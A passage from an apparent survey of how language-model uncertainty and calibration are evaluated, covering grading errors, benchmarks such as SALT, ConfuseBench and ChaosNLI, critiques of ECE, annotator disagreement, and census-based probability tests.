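Another proposal is to change the scoring. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If wrong answers scored −1, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and abstaining would be the better choice.

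### What a right-or-wrong grade leaves out

Many questions have several valid answers. A model asked to name a renewable energy source might answer solar, wind, hydro and geothermal equally often. Every answer is right, but confidence measured by agreement among samples is only 0.25. If the answer key lists only "solar", a quarter of the answers will be marked right, and the model will look perfectly calibrated because the key is incomplete.

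For *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) collected 2,042 questions with complete lists of valid answers: 642 on world knowledge, 400 in mathematics and 1,000 on common sense. One question asks for the judges in the first season of a television talent show. They tested how well several confidence measures separated right from wrong answers on these questions and on similar ones with a single answer. For Llama 3 8B, the highest token probability had an AUROC of 68% on the single-answer questions and 59% on MAQA. Agreement among repeated responses still predicted correctness fairly well on MAQA.

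MAQA's lists contain no probabilities, and Yang and colleagues say they did not test calibration. It's also unclear what the true probabilities would be. For example, the question about the judges asks for all of them, so the complete answer is certain. Only the order varies, and a probability for the first name would describe how people usually order the list. Other researchers later created MAQA*, a version that adds answer frequencies from text to MAQA questions.

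A grade also provides little information about the probability for an individual question. Repeated attempts can reveal a model's own success rate, as in the *Blind Spots* study, but not the probability of an outcome that happens only once.

The grades can be wrong. Chen, Da and colleagues discuss this problem in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026). One well-known study counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.3. That rule would accept "The treaty was signed in 1848" when the reference has 1748, because five of the six words match. Other researchers grade answers with a second language model, which also makes errors. Chen and colleagues reproduce a result in which the ranking of confidence methods changed with the threshold for counting an answer as correct.

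Even random grading errors distort measured calibration. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to a set of answers, 95% of them are right, and the grader marks a random 5% incorrectly. The share of answers marked right is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. A perfectly calibrated model therefore appears overconfident by 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the difference between many pairs of good models.

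Grading errors that correlate with the confidence measure can be worse than uncorrelated ones, because they can make a poor measure look good. For example, suppose a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, and the confidence measure multiplies token probabilities, which gives long answers low scores. The measure will seem to predict the model's errors even if length is unrelated to correctness.

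### Removing grading errors with SALT

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid these errors by generating tasks whose full answers a program can compute. Their benchmark is called SALT. Its main results cover six tasks:

- multiplying two matrices;
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another;
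- predicting the output of a Python function;
- deducing the truth values of logical variables;
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement;
- listing, in order, all words of one category in a passage.

A program splits each response into small units, such as single matrix entries, and checks whether each one exactly matches the correct unit in the same position. The six tasks contain over 50,000 units. Researchers can generate new units at any time, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

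In tests of more than 50 models, confidence was much better at ranking whole lines than single units. For comparisons of units within the same response, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. A user might therefore learn which row of a matrix is suspect, but not which number in it.

The researchers compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning, either by prompting models to reason or by choosing models trained to do so. In relative terms, reasoning increased the share of correct units by 78% and improved ECE by 61%, but reduced AUROC by 23%. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the improvement in ECE to higher accuracy, which fits Müller and colleagues' warning about ECE.

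Errors within a response were correlated. When about 15% of the earlier units were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, the researchers edited earlier letters in the DNA task, where each correct letter depends only on the input. Introducing errors made the next letter more likely to be wrong. Thousands of units from a few hundred long responses therefore provide less evidence about calibration than the same number of separate questions.

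Exact grading also requires choosing what counts as an error. Because SALT matches units by position, skipping one DNA letter puts all the later letters out of place. Amit and colleagues tried a more flexible alignment, which changed the results on some tasks. They kept the strict version because they consider it more realistic for long answers.

In SALT, the true probability of the correct answer is always 1, so the true distribution has zero entropy and a model's log loss equals its KL divergence from that distribution. For example, a model that gives the correct matrix entry a probability of 0.7 has a log loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36 nats, all of it avoidable. Researchers can measure the avoidable error on a single item, which they normally can't do with one recorded label.

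But they can do so only for questions whose answers are certain. The best possible model on SALT is always right and 100% confident. A model that is always 100% confident would do badly on the earlier loan example, where the correct forecast for half the borrowers is 50%. SALT can't reveal this failure because it has no questions for which an intermediate probability is correct.

### Labels for the source of uncertainty

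Some benchmarks record why a question is uncertain. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConfuseBench, which has 650 cases from five datasets. In 250 cases the model lacks a necessary document, in 250 the question is ambiguous, and in 150 the problem is too hard for the model. The model must choose whether to search for documents, ask the user or reason further.

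The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the source of uncertainty in 55% of cases. Always answering "ambiguous" would score 38%, and some models did little better. Llama 3 70B recognised 97% of the ambiguous cases but only 2% of those that were too hard for it, because it labelled nearly every case ambiguous. For example, when a user asked for a yoga class in New York and the documents covered London, a model might ask whether the user meant London.

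The labels in ConfuseBench depend partly on the question and partly on the models used to build the dataset. ConfuseBench classifies a case as too hard if a model failed even with all the relevant documents, and as missing a document if the model succeeded with the full set but failed without some of them. A stronger model might succeed in both cases.

*Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CV-MedBench, a medical benchmark whose test set has 5,029 multiple-choice questions, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. A language model created the ambiguous versions by leaving out clinical details, replacing exact terms with vague ones or adding a mild contradiction. For example, one clear question gives a pregnant patient's age, stage of pregnancy, symptoms and test results. The ambiguous version includes only that she is pregnant, feels pain when urinating and has tried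 home remedies without success. Two reviewers checked 200 rewritten questions, and each found real ambiguity in 96% of them.

The researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the answer distribution, but they label every clear question 0 and every ambiguous one 1. They explain that finer ratings would be subjective and annotators would disagree about them. As a result, a question with two equally likely answers (0.69 nats of entropy) gets the same label as one with four (1.39 nats).

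The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to detect the ambiguous versions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to almost 1 across four models and three groups of questions. For a user's question about an itchy rash, it output 0.82, which estimates the probability that the question belongs to the ambiguous class, not how the possible answers are distributed. The classifier may also partly detect the style of the rewriting, because a language model wrote all the ambiguous versions, while the clear ones came from existing medical datasets. The labels are still useful in practice, since accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points on average when the researchers replaced every question the classifier flagged with its clear version.

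### Testing whether confidences fit together

Matta and colleagues propose checking whether a model's confidences obey the rules of probability, which doesn't require knowing the true probability of any answer. For instance, if the confidences are probabilities, those of mutually exclusive answers can't add up to more than 1.

The researchers tested this rule on the SimpleQA questions by grouping each set of 16 answers by meaning and adding up the groups' confidences. The totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 with stated confidence and 4.1 with the true-or-false method. The model often produced several incompatible answers and gave each a confidence close to 1 when asked about it separately. Researchers can therefore tell without an answer key that these numbers can't be probabilities of being right. Agreement among samples always satisfies the rule, because the groups' shares of the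 samples add up to 1.

Matta and colleagues compared confidence on two-step questions, such as "In which country was the director of this film born?", with confidence on easier versions that supply the director's name. They argue that anyone who can answer the full question can also answer the easier one, so confidence in the easier one should be at least as high. When they measured confidence by agreement among 16 answers, it was lower on the easier question in 31% of cases. Stated confidence was lower on the easier question in only 4.9% of cases, but mainly because it was almost always close to 1.

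Researchers have concluded that confidence measures can appear well calibrated and still be incoherent. The evidence that these measures appear well calibrated is weak, because even agreement among samples had a calibration error of 0.25 on SimpleQA.

Some of the 31% may also be sampling noise. If a model's true agreement rate were 70% on both versions of a question, two independent sets of 16 answers would show a lower rate on the easier version about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues reply that another of their inconsistency measures, sensitivity to rewording, increased when they drew more samples, but that doesn't show how much noise affected the two-step test.

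The rule itself is also flawed, because even a perfectly coherent forecaster can break it. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the director was a certain French woman, and so gives France a probability of about 0.9. If the easier question reveals that the director was someone else, whose birthplace the forecaster doesn't know, its confidence should fall. The easier question adds information, and new information can make an answer less certain. A fall in confidence is a contradiction only if the model already knew who the director was.

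The researchers also compared a model's confidence on the full question with the product of its confidences on the two steps. For Llama 3 8B, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between the two from 0.244 to 0.144 and also improved calibration. This is an exception to their summary claim that common ways of improving calibration leave such inconsistencies unchanged.

A model can pass these checks and still give inaccurate probabilities. A forecaster who gives each of ten horses a 10% chance is coherent even if one of them wins nearly every race. The checks can show that a set of probabilities is incoherent, but not how far each one is from p*(x).

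### Whether uncertainty has a ground truth

Chen and colleagues argue that "uncertainty has no direct ground truth", because nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be. Researchers instead assume that high uncertainty should go with wrong answers, and they test this with grades that may be unreliable.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of measuring uncertainty on the same model and dataset. They took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain and calculated the overlap between two methods as the number of questions they shared divided by the number in either set. The overlap was between 0.08 and 0.22, where 1 would mean identical sets. The methods picked out mostly different questions as uncertain, and without an external standard one can't say which method is right.

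The argument holds for most questions in ordinary benchmarks, but not when the process that produces the outcome is known. The probability that a fair die shows a six is 1/6. If a model says 0.3, its KL divergence from the truth is

(1/6) ln((1/6)/0.3) + (5/6) ln((5/6)/0.7) ≈ 0.047 nats.

The ground truth here is the probability of the outcome given the description of the die, which can be calculated without rolling the die or grading an answer. It doesn't describe the model's internal state, which remains unobserved.

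Chen and colleagues consider a related objection, that a measure of uncertainty should describe what the model believes, even if the belief is false. They accept that such a measure is useful for research, but they think safety requires one that separates right answers from wrong ones, because an accurate report of high confidence in a false statement would mislead the user.

They therefore propose that every method should first pass tests in settings where a program can check the answer, such as code and mathematics. This would remove unreliable graders but, like SALT, would cover only questions whose answers are certain. Dice and other random processes with known rules would also allow objective checking, and they would show whether a model can give a probability of 1/6 when that is correct.

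## Probabilities estimated from many human annotators

The most direct way to estimate a probability for a single question is to ask many people and record every answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of 4,645 questions. Researchers still use it to test whether a language model's probabilities match the spread of human judgments.

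### The task and the choice of questions

In natural language inference (NLI), an annotator reads a short text and then a statement, and decides whether the statement is definitely correct given the text (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One text in ChaosNLI describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Of the 100 annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

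Nie and colleagues took their questions from three older datasets. The parts of SNLI and MNLI they used already had five labels per question, and they kept only the questions on which the most popular label had three of the five votes. This gave them 1,514 questions from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. The other 1,532 questions are the whole development set of αNLI, in which annotators see the beginning and end of a story and choose the more likely of two events in between.

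About two thirds of ChaosNLI consists of questions on which annotators had already disagreed. In a pilot study, the researchers collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI questions on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of these labels was about 40% of that for the SNLI questions in ChaosNLI. A model's average error on ChaosNLI is therefore a poor guide to its error on ordinary NLI questions.

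### Checking annotators without using disagreement

Annotation projects often look for careless workers by comparing each person's labels with everyone else's. Nie and colleagues couldn't do this, because it would have removed the disagreement they wanted to measure. They instead tested annotators on questions with an almost undisputed answer. To find such questions, they collected 50 labels for each candidate and kept those on which more than 95% of people agreed. The tests had three stages:

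1. New annotators had to answer five easy test questions without a mistake. For SNLI and MNLI, 39.9% failed.
2. Those who passed practised on 10 to 12 more, with corrections, and needed at least 75% right to continue.
3. During the real work, about one question in ten was a hidden test. The researchers blocked anyone who fell below 75% or made four mistakes in a row.

The last two stages removed 14.1% of the SNLI and MNLI annotators. The remaining annotators' accuracy rose with practice to about 92%, so even experienced annotators gave the unpopular answer to about 8% of the test questions. If they did the same on a real question with one clear answer, its labels would split 92–8, and it would appear to have 0.28 nats of entropy instead of zero. Some of the 8% may be sincere minority readings, but the test can't distinguish these from mistakes.

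Annotators who felt uncertain were instructed to choose whichever category they thought best, so the shares measure how much people differ from one another and leave out each person's own doubt. If 100 people are each 60% confident that entailment is right, all 100 may choose it, and the recorded share will be 100%.

### What 100 labels cost

Nie and colleagues paid up to $0.50 on average for a batch of ten questions. The 464,500 labels make 46,450 batches, so they paid at most about $23,000 for them. That figure excludes platform fees, test questions and the work of annotators who were later rejected. Collection took about a month, mainly because of quality control.

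The labels cost about 5 cents each, or $5 per question. Keeping the standard error within 0.01 would take 2,500 labels per question, which would cost $125 per question and over half a million dollars for the whole dataset. Questions that require doctors or lawyers would cost much more, because the median annotator here spent only 10 to 13 seconds on a question and needed no special knowledge.

### How often the recorded answer changed

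With 100 labels per question, the researchers could check whether the original datasets had recorded the most common answer.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Original labels per question | Most common label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% |

Such changes can happen without anyone making a mistake. If the population splits 60–40 on a question, a majority of five randomly chosen people will choose the less popular answer about 32% of the time. Some of the changes were extreme, though. One text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

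The rates are high partly because the researchers selected contentious questions. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set, which have about 10,000 questions each. That is still enough to matter when comparing two models whose accuracy differs by a few percentage points.

To test whether the shares were reproducible, Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of annotators for another 100 labels on a random sample of questions. The average Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, was between 0.04 and 0.07. The best models of 2020 were at a distance of 0.21 or more from the human shares. On the MNLI questions, all nine models did worse than a uniform guess of one third for each label.

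The small distance between the two groups shows that the shares are stable for these annotators and this task. The shares may still include mistakes, because a constant rate of careless answers would also be reproducible.

### Why ECE fails when people disagree

Most calibration studies reduce the labels to the majority answer and compute ECE against it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this penalises a model for correctly predicting how annotators are split. They considered an oracle that outputs the exact share of annotators who chose each answer, so if 60 of 100 choose entailment, it gives entailment 60%. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority label. Its accuracy on questions where its confidence is 60% is therefore 100%, and ECE counts the gap of 0.40 as calibration error.

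On the SNLI questions in ChaosNLI, the oracle, which reproduced people's judgments exactly, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained on SNLI, was often wrong about those judgments but counted as better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.14.

Baan and colleagues proposed three measures that compare a model's probabilities with the human shares on each question:

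- **Distribution error** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. It ranges from 0 to 1.
- **Entropy error** is the entropy of the model's distribution minus the entropy of the human one. It is positive if the model is less decided than the annotators are as a group.
- **The ranking score** is the share of questions on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the annotators.

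Suppose annotators split 60–30–10 over entailment, neutral and contradiction. A model that outputs 30–60–10 has an entropy error of zero because it gives the same three numbers in a different order, but it wrongly ranks neutral above entailment. A model that outputs 90–8–2 ranks the labels correctly but is far too confident, with an entropy error of −0.52 nats. Both models have a distribution error of 0.30.

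The researchers then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This makes all the predictions either more or less extreme without changing the order of the labels.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Exact human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
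| Mean distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Mean absolute entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Same ranking as annotators | 62% | 62% | 100% |

Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost four fifths but hardly changed its distribution error. It reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of questions on which RoBERTa was almost exactly right. As a realistic target, the researchers built predictors from random samples of 20 of the 100 human votes. RoBERTa had far more large errors than these predictors, both before and after scaling.

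Distribution error rewards honest probabilities only when the human shares are known accurately, although Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule. With one label per question, it equals 1 minus the probability the model gave to that label, so a model would get the best expected score by putting 100% on the most common answer, even if people split 60–40. KL divergence and log loss don't have this problem, so they are safer when there are few annotators.

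The oracle scores badly more because of the majority vote than because of ECE itself. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) kept ECE but scored models against a randomly drawn annotator's label, averaging over 100 draws. The oracle passes this test because a random annotator agrees 60% of the time with answers to which it assigns 60% probability.

Tao and colleagues tested a larger RoBERTa model on the SNLI and MNLI questions. Its ECE against random annotators was 27.8% before temperature scaling and 10.6% after scaling fitted to majority labels. Fitting the scaling to the share of annotators who chose each label lowered ECE to 3.2%, and fitting it to one random annotator's label per question worked just as well.

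Even this version of ECE gives little information about individual questions. Moving from ordinary temperature scaling to the other kind cut ECE by more than two thirds, but it lowered the model's log loss against the human shares only from 0.886 to 0.862 nats. The average KL divergence fell by the same 0.024 nats. Ordinary scaling had already reduced log loss by 0.498 nats, mostly because the model was so overconfident at the start. Temperature scaling can therefore bring a model much closer to human judgments on average, but it applies the same correction to every question and can't identify which ones divide people.

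### Results for newer models

RoBERTa and the other models in these studies are now outdated. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models from 2025, including versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, on ChaosNLI. They measured each model's probabilities for the answer options before and after it wrote out its reasoning.

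Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human shares in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement did not depend on accuracy. On the MNLI questions, Qwen3's agreement with the majority label fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human shares fell from 0.093 to 0.080. These divergences aren't comparable with the 2020 results, which used the square root.

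The researchers also gave the reasoning written by one model to another model and compared the results for all pairs. On the MNLI questions, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence. The model that read the text accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence. This suggests that reasoning largely determines which answer ranks first but has much less influence on how the remaining probability is divided.

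Training a model on majority labels can make its probabilities match human annotators less closely. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ChaosNLI. Rewarding the model for putting high probability on the majority label raised its accuracy from 60% to 70%, but its Jensen–Shannon distance from the distribution of annotators' labels also rose, from 0.375 to 0.477. Rewarding it for matching that distribution instead reduced the distance to 0.181 and raised accuracy to 77%.

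*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of human and LLM probability judgments. Its 210 questions are based on an older test of common sense. In one, a drought has occurred in a region, and participants use a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely it is that the crops perished. Each question has 25 to 30 ratings from people who passed attention checks. ChaosNLI's forced choice records only the disagreement between people, while the slider also records each person's doubt.

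The ratings were reproducible. When 30 new participants rated 30 of the questions, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages. Participants never closely agreed on a rating near the middle of the scale for any question. An average of 50 therefore reflects a spread of opinions, and someone who saw only the average might wrongly assume that everyone thought the event had an even chance.

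Kamath and colleagues asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a rating 30 times per question. The models matched people well on events that people considered very likely or very unlikely. They rarely gave ratings near the middle, although GPT-5 did so somewhat more than the others. Gemini 3's answers varied less than the human ratings on every one of the 210 questions. In follow-up tests on 30 questions, models still varied less than people when generation was made more random or when they were asked to adopt different personas. Combining the answers of all eight models brought them closer to the human ratings, but not as close as two groups of people were to each other.

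These results show that the models don't reproduce human ratings, but not that their probabilities are wrong. Nobody measured how often crops perish after a drought, so if people's average rating is 70 and a model outputs 95, the model may be closer to the real frequency.

### Whether disagreement counts as uncertainty

In every dataset that treats the share of annotators who choose a label as a probability, that share may differ from the chance that the label is correct. If 60 of 100 annotators label a claim true, the split might reflect an ambiguous sentence, differing values or mistakes, and the chance that the claim is true need not be 60% in any of these cases.

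Ambiguity explains many of the splits in ChaosNLI. *Distributed NLI* (Zhou, Nie and Bansal, 2021) discusses an example whose premise is that there is a legend here and whose hypothesis is that there is a well-known hero here. Entailment received 57 votes, neutral 42 and contradiction one. Some annotators presumably took "a legend" to mean a famous person, while others allowed that it could mean a story. The 57% describes how people read the sentence rather than a fact about the place, and most of the disagreement would disappear if the speaker explained which meaning was intended.

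Language models also provide some evidence that the texts themselves cause much disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators and found that the models disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on the texts that divided people. It attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the annotation instructions. But language models learn from human writing and may have picked up the same conflicting habits, so their disagreement isn't fully independent evidence.

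Mistakes are harder to measure, because a mistaken label looks the same as an unusual but valid one. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling like a survey measurement. Their basic model is

observed label = true label + item difficulty + annotator's tendencies + momentary slips.

For instance, an annotator without medical training might consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, which is a tendency. An annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is might still click the wrong button when tired, which is a slip. The 100 labels for each ChaosNLI item combine all these effects. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the share of annotators who choose each answer, but if most people in the pool believe something false, that estimate will still favor the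 wrong answer.

Two studies have checked how many of ChaosNLI's labels are mistakes. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of its MNLI questions by hand for labels that would be wrong under almost any reading. Only four questions had more than 10 such labels out of 100, and none had more than 16. This definition of a mistake is strict, and the reviewers included two of the dataset's creators.

For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 of the MNLI questions and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the annotators read everyone's explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and marked the ones that made sense. The researchers counted a label as a mistake if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

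The 500 questions initially had an average of 1.76 different labels each, or 878 in total. After the annotators rechecked their own labels, 749 remained, or 1.50 per question. At least one label was a mistake on 37.6% of the questions. When labels were instead kept only if most of the other annotators approved them, 642 remained. Mistakes are therefore common, but most of the variation remained after the annotators rechecked their own labels. The count of 749 may still understate the number of valid labels, because reading other people's arguments can persuade an annotator to abandon a defensible view.

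This checking took the four annotators about 41 hours each, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per question. Collecting 100 quick labels at the median speed in ChaosNLI also takes about 20 minutes. For the same labour, a researcher can get either a fairly precise estimate of the share of annotators who choose each label, with some mistakes included, or a checked list of valid answers without usable probabilities, since four votes leave a standard error of up to 0.25.

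Differences in values raise another problem, because people can disagree without anyone being uncertain. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One part has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India. For the other part, the researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age and ethnic group, who each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers later removed 19 of them for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

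Raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias and misinformation, so the data separate a rater's own doubt from disagreement with others. For example, a 60–40 split may consist entirely of "yes" and "no" answers. Aroyo and colleagues also found that Latino raters agreed with one another more than raters in other ethnic groups did.

Quality control is harder to justify for such questions. The people the researchers removed included some who had given every conversation the same label. That usually indicates carelessness, but someone with a very permissive view of safety could also label every conversation the same way. ChaosNLI's tests avoid this problem by using questions with an almost undisputed answer, but those are harder to find when the subject is values.

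### When human judgment is the target

Some researchers reply that for certain tasks, a model should predict the human distribution. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree about an ambiguous item, the distribution of their labels is the ground truth, and reducing it to one answer discards information. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) takes a related view, treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty in the item, and an annotator's reliability and confidence as signs of uncertainty in the measurement.

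This reply works well for NLI, which researchers generally define by the conclusions ordinary readers would draw rather than by strict logic. It also works for predicting how an audience will react to a joke or a warning. In such cases the outcome is the answer of a person chosen at random from the pool, and a 60–40 split directly estimates its probability. The input x must then include the instructions and the population as well as the text, since changing any of these can change the split.

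Whether the distribution of annotators' labels can serve as ground truth depends partly on how researchers set up the task. In their 2024 position paper, Baan and colleagues refer to a distinction between descriptive annotation, which invites people to give their own views, and prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one standard. Under a prescriptive standard, each item has one correct label and disagreement is error. A 60–40 split among moderators applying a written policy may show that the policy is unclear or that the moderators were poorly trained, but a model shouldn't learn that distribution.

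They also point out that a single human distribution is a simplification. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group find a remark offensive, the overall share is 50%, which describes neither group. A model that outputs 50% would match the pooled data but mislead anyone who wanted to know how either group would respond.

Next-word prediction is perhaps the clearest case in which human behaviour is the target, because it is the first task language models learn. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 short passages. It compares these guesses with the words that models generated, using the same distance as Baan and colleagues' distribution error.

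The average distance was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the larger model BLOOM and 0.76 for the version of ChatGPT then available through OpenAI's interface. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42. That baseline is high because 20 people can't cover all the plausible next words. The sample size that gives usable shares for three NLI labels is therefore far too small here. The models are old, but the baseline applies to any model tested on these data.

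ECE was misleading again. When Ilia and Aziz scored predictions against the readers' most common guess, the readers' own distribution had an ECE of 0.60, worse than GPT-2's 0.20. As with the NLI oracle, this happened because the most common guess always counted as correct, although on average only 40% of guesses matched it.

Ilia and Aziz also scored predictions against the word the author actually wrote, and found an ECE of 0.14 for the readers and 0.02 for GPT-2. They take this as further evidence against ECE, but the author's word is a real outcome and not a majority vote, so the comparison is a fair test of calibration to the author's choices, which is a different quantity. The share of readers who guessed a word was not a very accurate estimate of how often the author had used it, and GPT-2 was better calibrated even though its distribution was far from the readers' guesses.

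## Probabilities from population records and resolved events

Census forms record what people earn, so a test built on them doesn't depend on annotators' opinions. Researchers have used such records, and events in the news, to check whether a model's probabilities match how often outcomes occur.

### Census records as questions

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, introduced folktexts, a software package that turns US census data into questions. The data come from the American Community Survey and cover about 3.2 million anonymous people. Each question lists some facts about one person and asks about another fact in the same record. There are five ready-made tasks:

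- whether a worker earns more than $50,000 a year;
- whether a person under 65 with a low income has public health insurance;
- whether a person aged 18 to 35 moved house in the past year;
- whether a person has a job;
- whether a worker's commute takes more than 20 minutes.

The listed facts don't determine the answer, since two human resources managers with the same age, education and working hours can have incomes on either side of $50,000. The best possible model would therefore often give an intermediate probability, which is never correct on benchmarks such as SALT.

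The prompt first names the population, US residents surveyed in 2018, because the same facts about a person would correspond to different incomes in another country or decade. Cruz and colleagues obtained a probability in two ways. In the multiple-choice format, they compared the model's next-token probabilities for the answers A and B, as in the true-or-false method, and averaged over both orders of the answers. In the numeric format, they asked the model for the probability as a number between 0 and 1.

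They tested 17 models from 2023 and 2024, including eight pairs of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. On the income task, the base models' multiple-choice probabilities clustered around 0.5, while the instruction-tuned versions often gave values near 0 or 1. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 on average, and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 0.22. ECE was higher after instruction tuning in six of the eight pairs.

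Asking for a number lowered ECE for eight of the nine instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05. These models evidently encoded some information about how uncertain incomes are, but their choice between A and B did not reflect it.

The researchers also varied the true uncertainty by giving Mixtral 8x7B only a person's birthplace and race, then adding more facts two at a time. Both the base and instruction-tuned versions became more confident as the facts accumulated, but the instruction-tuned version gave much more extreme answers, even with few facts. The standard deviation of its probabilities was between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

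Population records also provide a benchmark for the Brier score. In the income task, 37% of people earn more than $50,000, so a constant forecast of 0.37 has a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.233. Eight of the 17 models scored worse in the multiple-choice format. XGBoost, a standard prediction method for tabular data, scored 0.13 after training on 1.5 million records, while instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B scored 0.27. Part of each score is unavoidable because people with the same recorded characteristics can have different incomes. This part is the same for both models and can't exceed XGBoost's score, so at least about 0.14 of Llama's score was avoidable.

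ECE was misleading here too, much as it was for the constant predictor in the loan example. On the question of who had moved house, the probabilities stated by instruction-tuned Gemma 2B had an ECE of 0.02, as low as that of a logistic regression trained on census data. But their AUROC was 0.50, so they separated movers from other people no better than chance.

With so many records, researchers can also check calibration within groups. Instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that averaged 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same actual frequency of high incomes.

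### Later tests on records

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) used the folktexts software on 31 datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and transport. It created 316 tasks by also using other columns as the outcome to predict. The median ECE across datasets was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B.

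Besides being overconfident, models gave probabilities that were consistently too high or consistently too low on many datasets, although they often ranked people fairly well. Performance also varied greatly between outcomes in the same dataset, so a good result on one outcome in a medical dataset is weak evidence of a good result on another. For GPT-4o mini, the choice of dataset explained only 19% of the variation in AUROC.

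*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares models' guesses about voters' ethnic groups with voter records. In Florida, GPT-4o's token probabilities were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a standard method based on surnames and census tables. A simple classifier trained on a language model's labels had an ECE of 0.03, which suggests that the labels were more informative than the model's own probabilities.

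The calibration figures in these later studies still come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they say little about current ones.

### How many people share the same facts

To measure p*(x) for one description, a researcher needs many people who match it. Each description in the income task lists ten facts about a person, including age, birthplace, weekly working hours and one of more than 500 occupations. Even 500 occupations, 50 ages, 50 values for working hours and two sexes make 2.5 million combinations, but the researchers used fewer than 1.7 million people for this task. Some profiles repeat because many people share common jobs and a 40-hour week, but most full profiles probably match only a few people, often just one, and one person's outcome can't determine p*.

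Shorter descriptions solve this problem. If a question gives only a person's age group, sex and level of education, thousands of people may match. With 2,500 matches, the share of high earners has a standard error of at most 0.01. The data already exist, so nobody has to pay for new labels. The same person can also count towards many questions. For example, a 45-year-old nurse counts towards questions about nurses and questions about people in their forties.

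However, the result applies only to the shorter description. The share of high earners among women in their forties doesn't show what probability a model should give for one who manages a hospital and works 60 hours a week.

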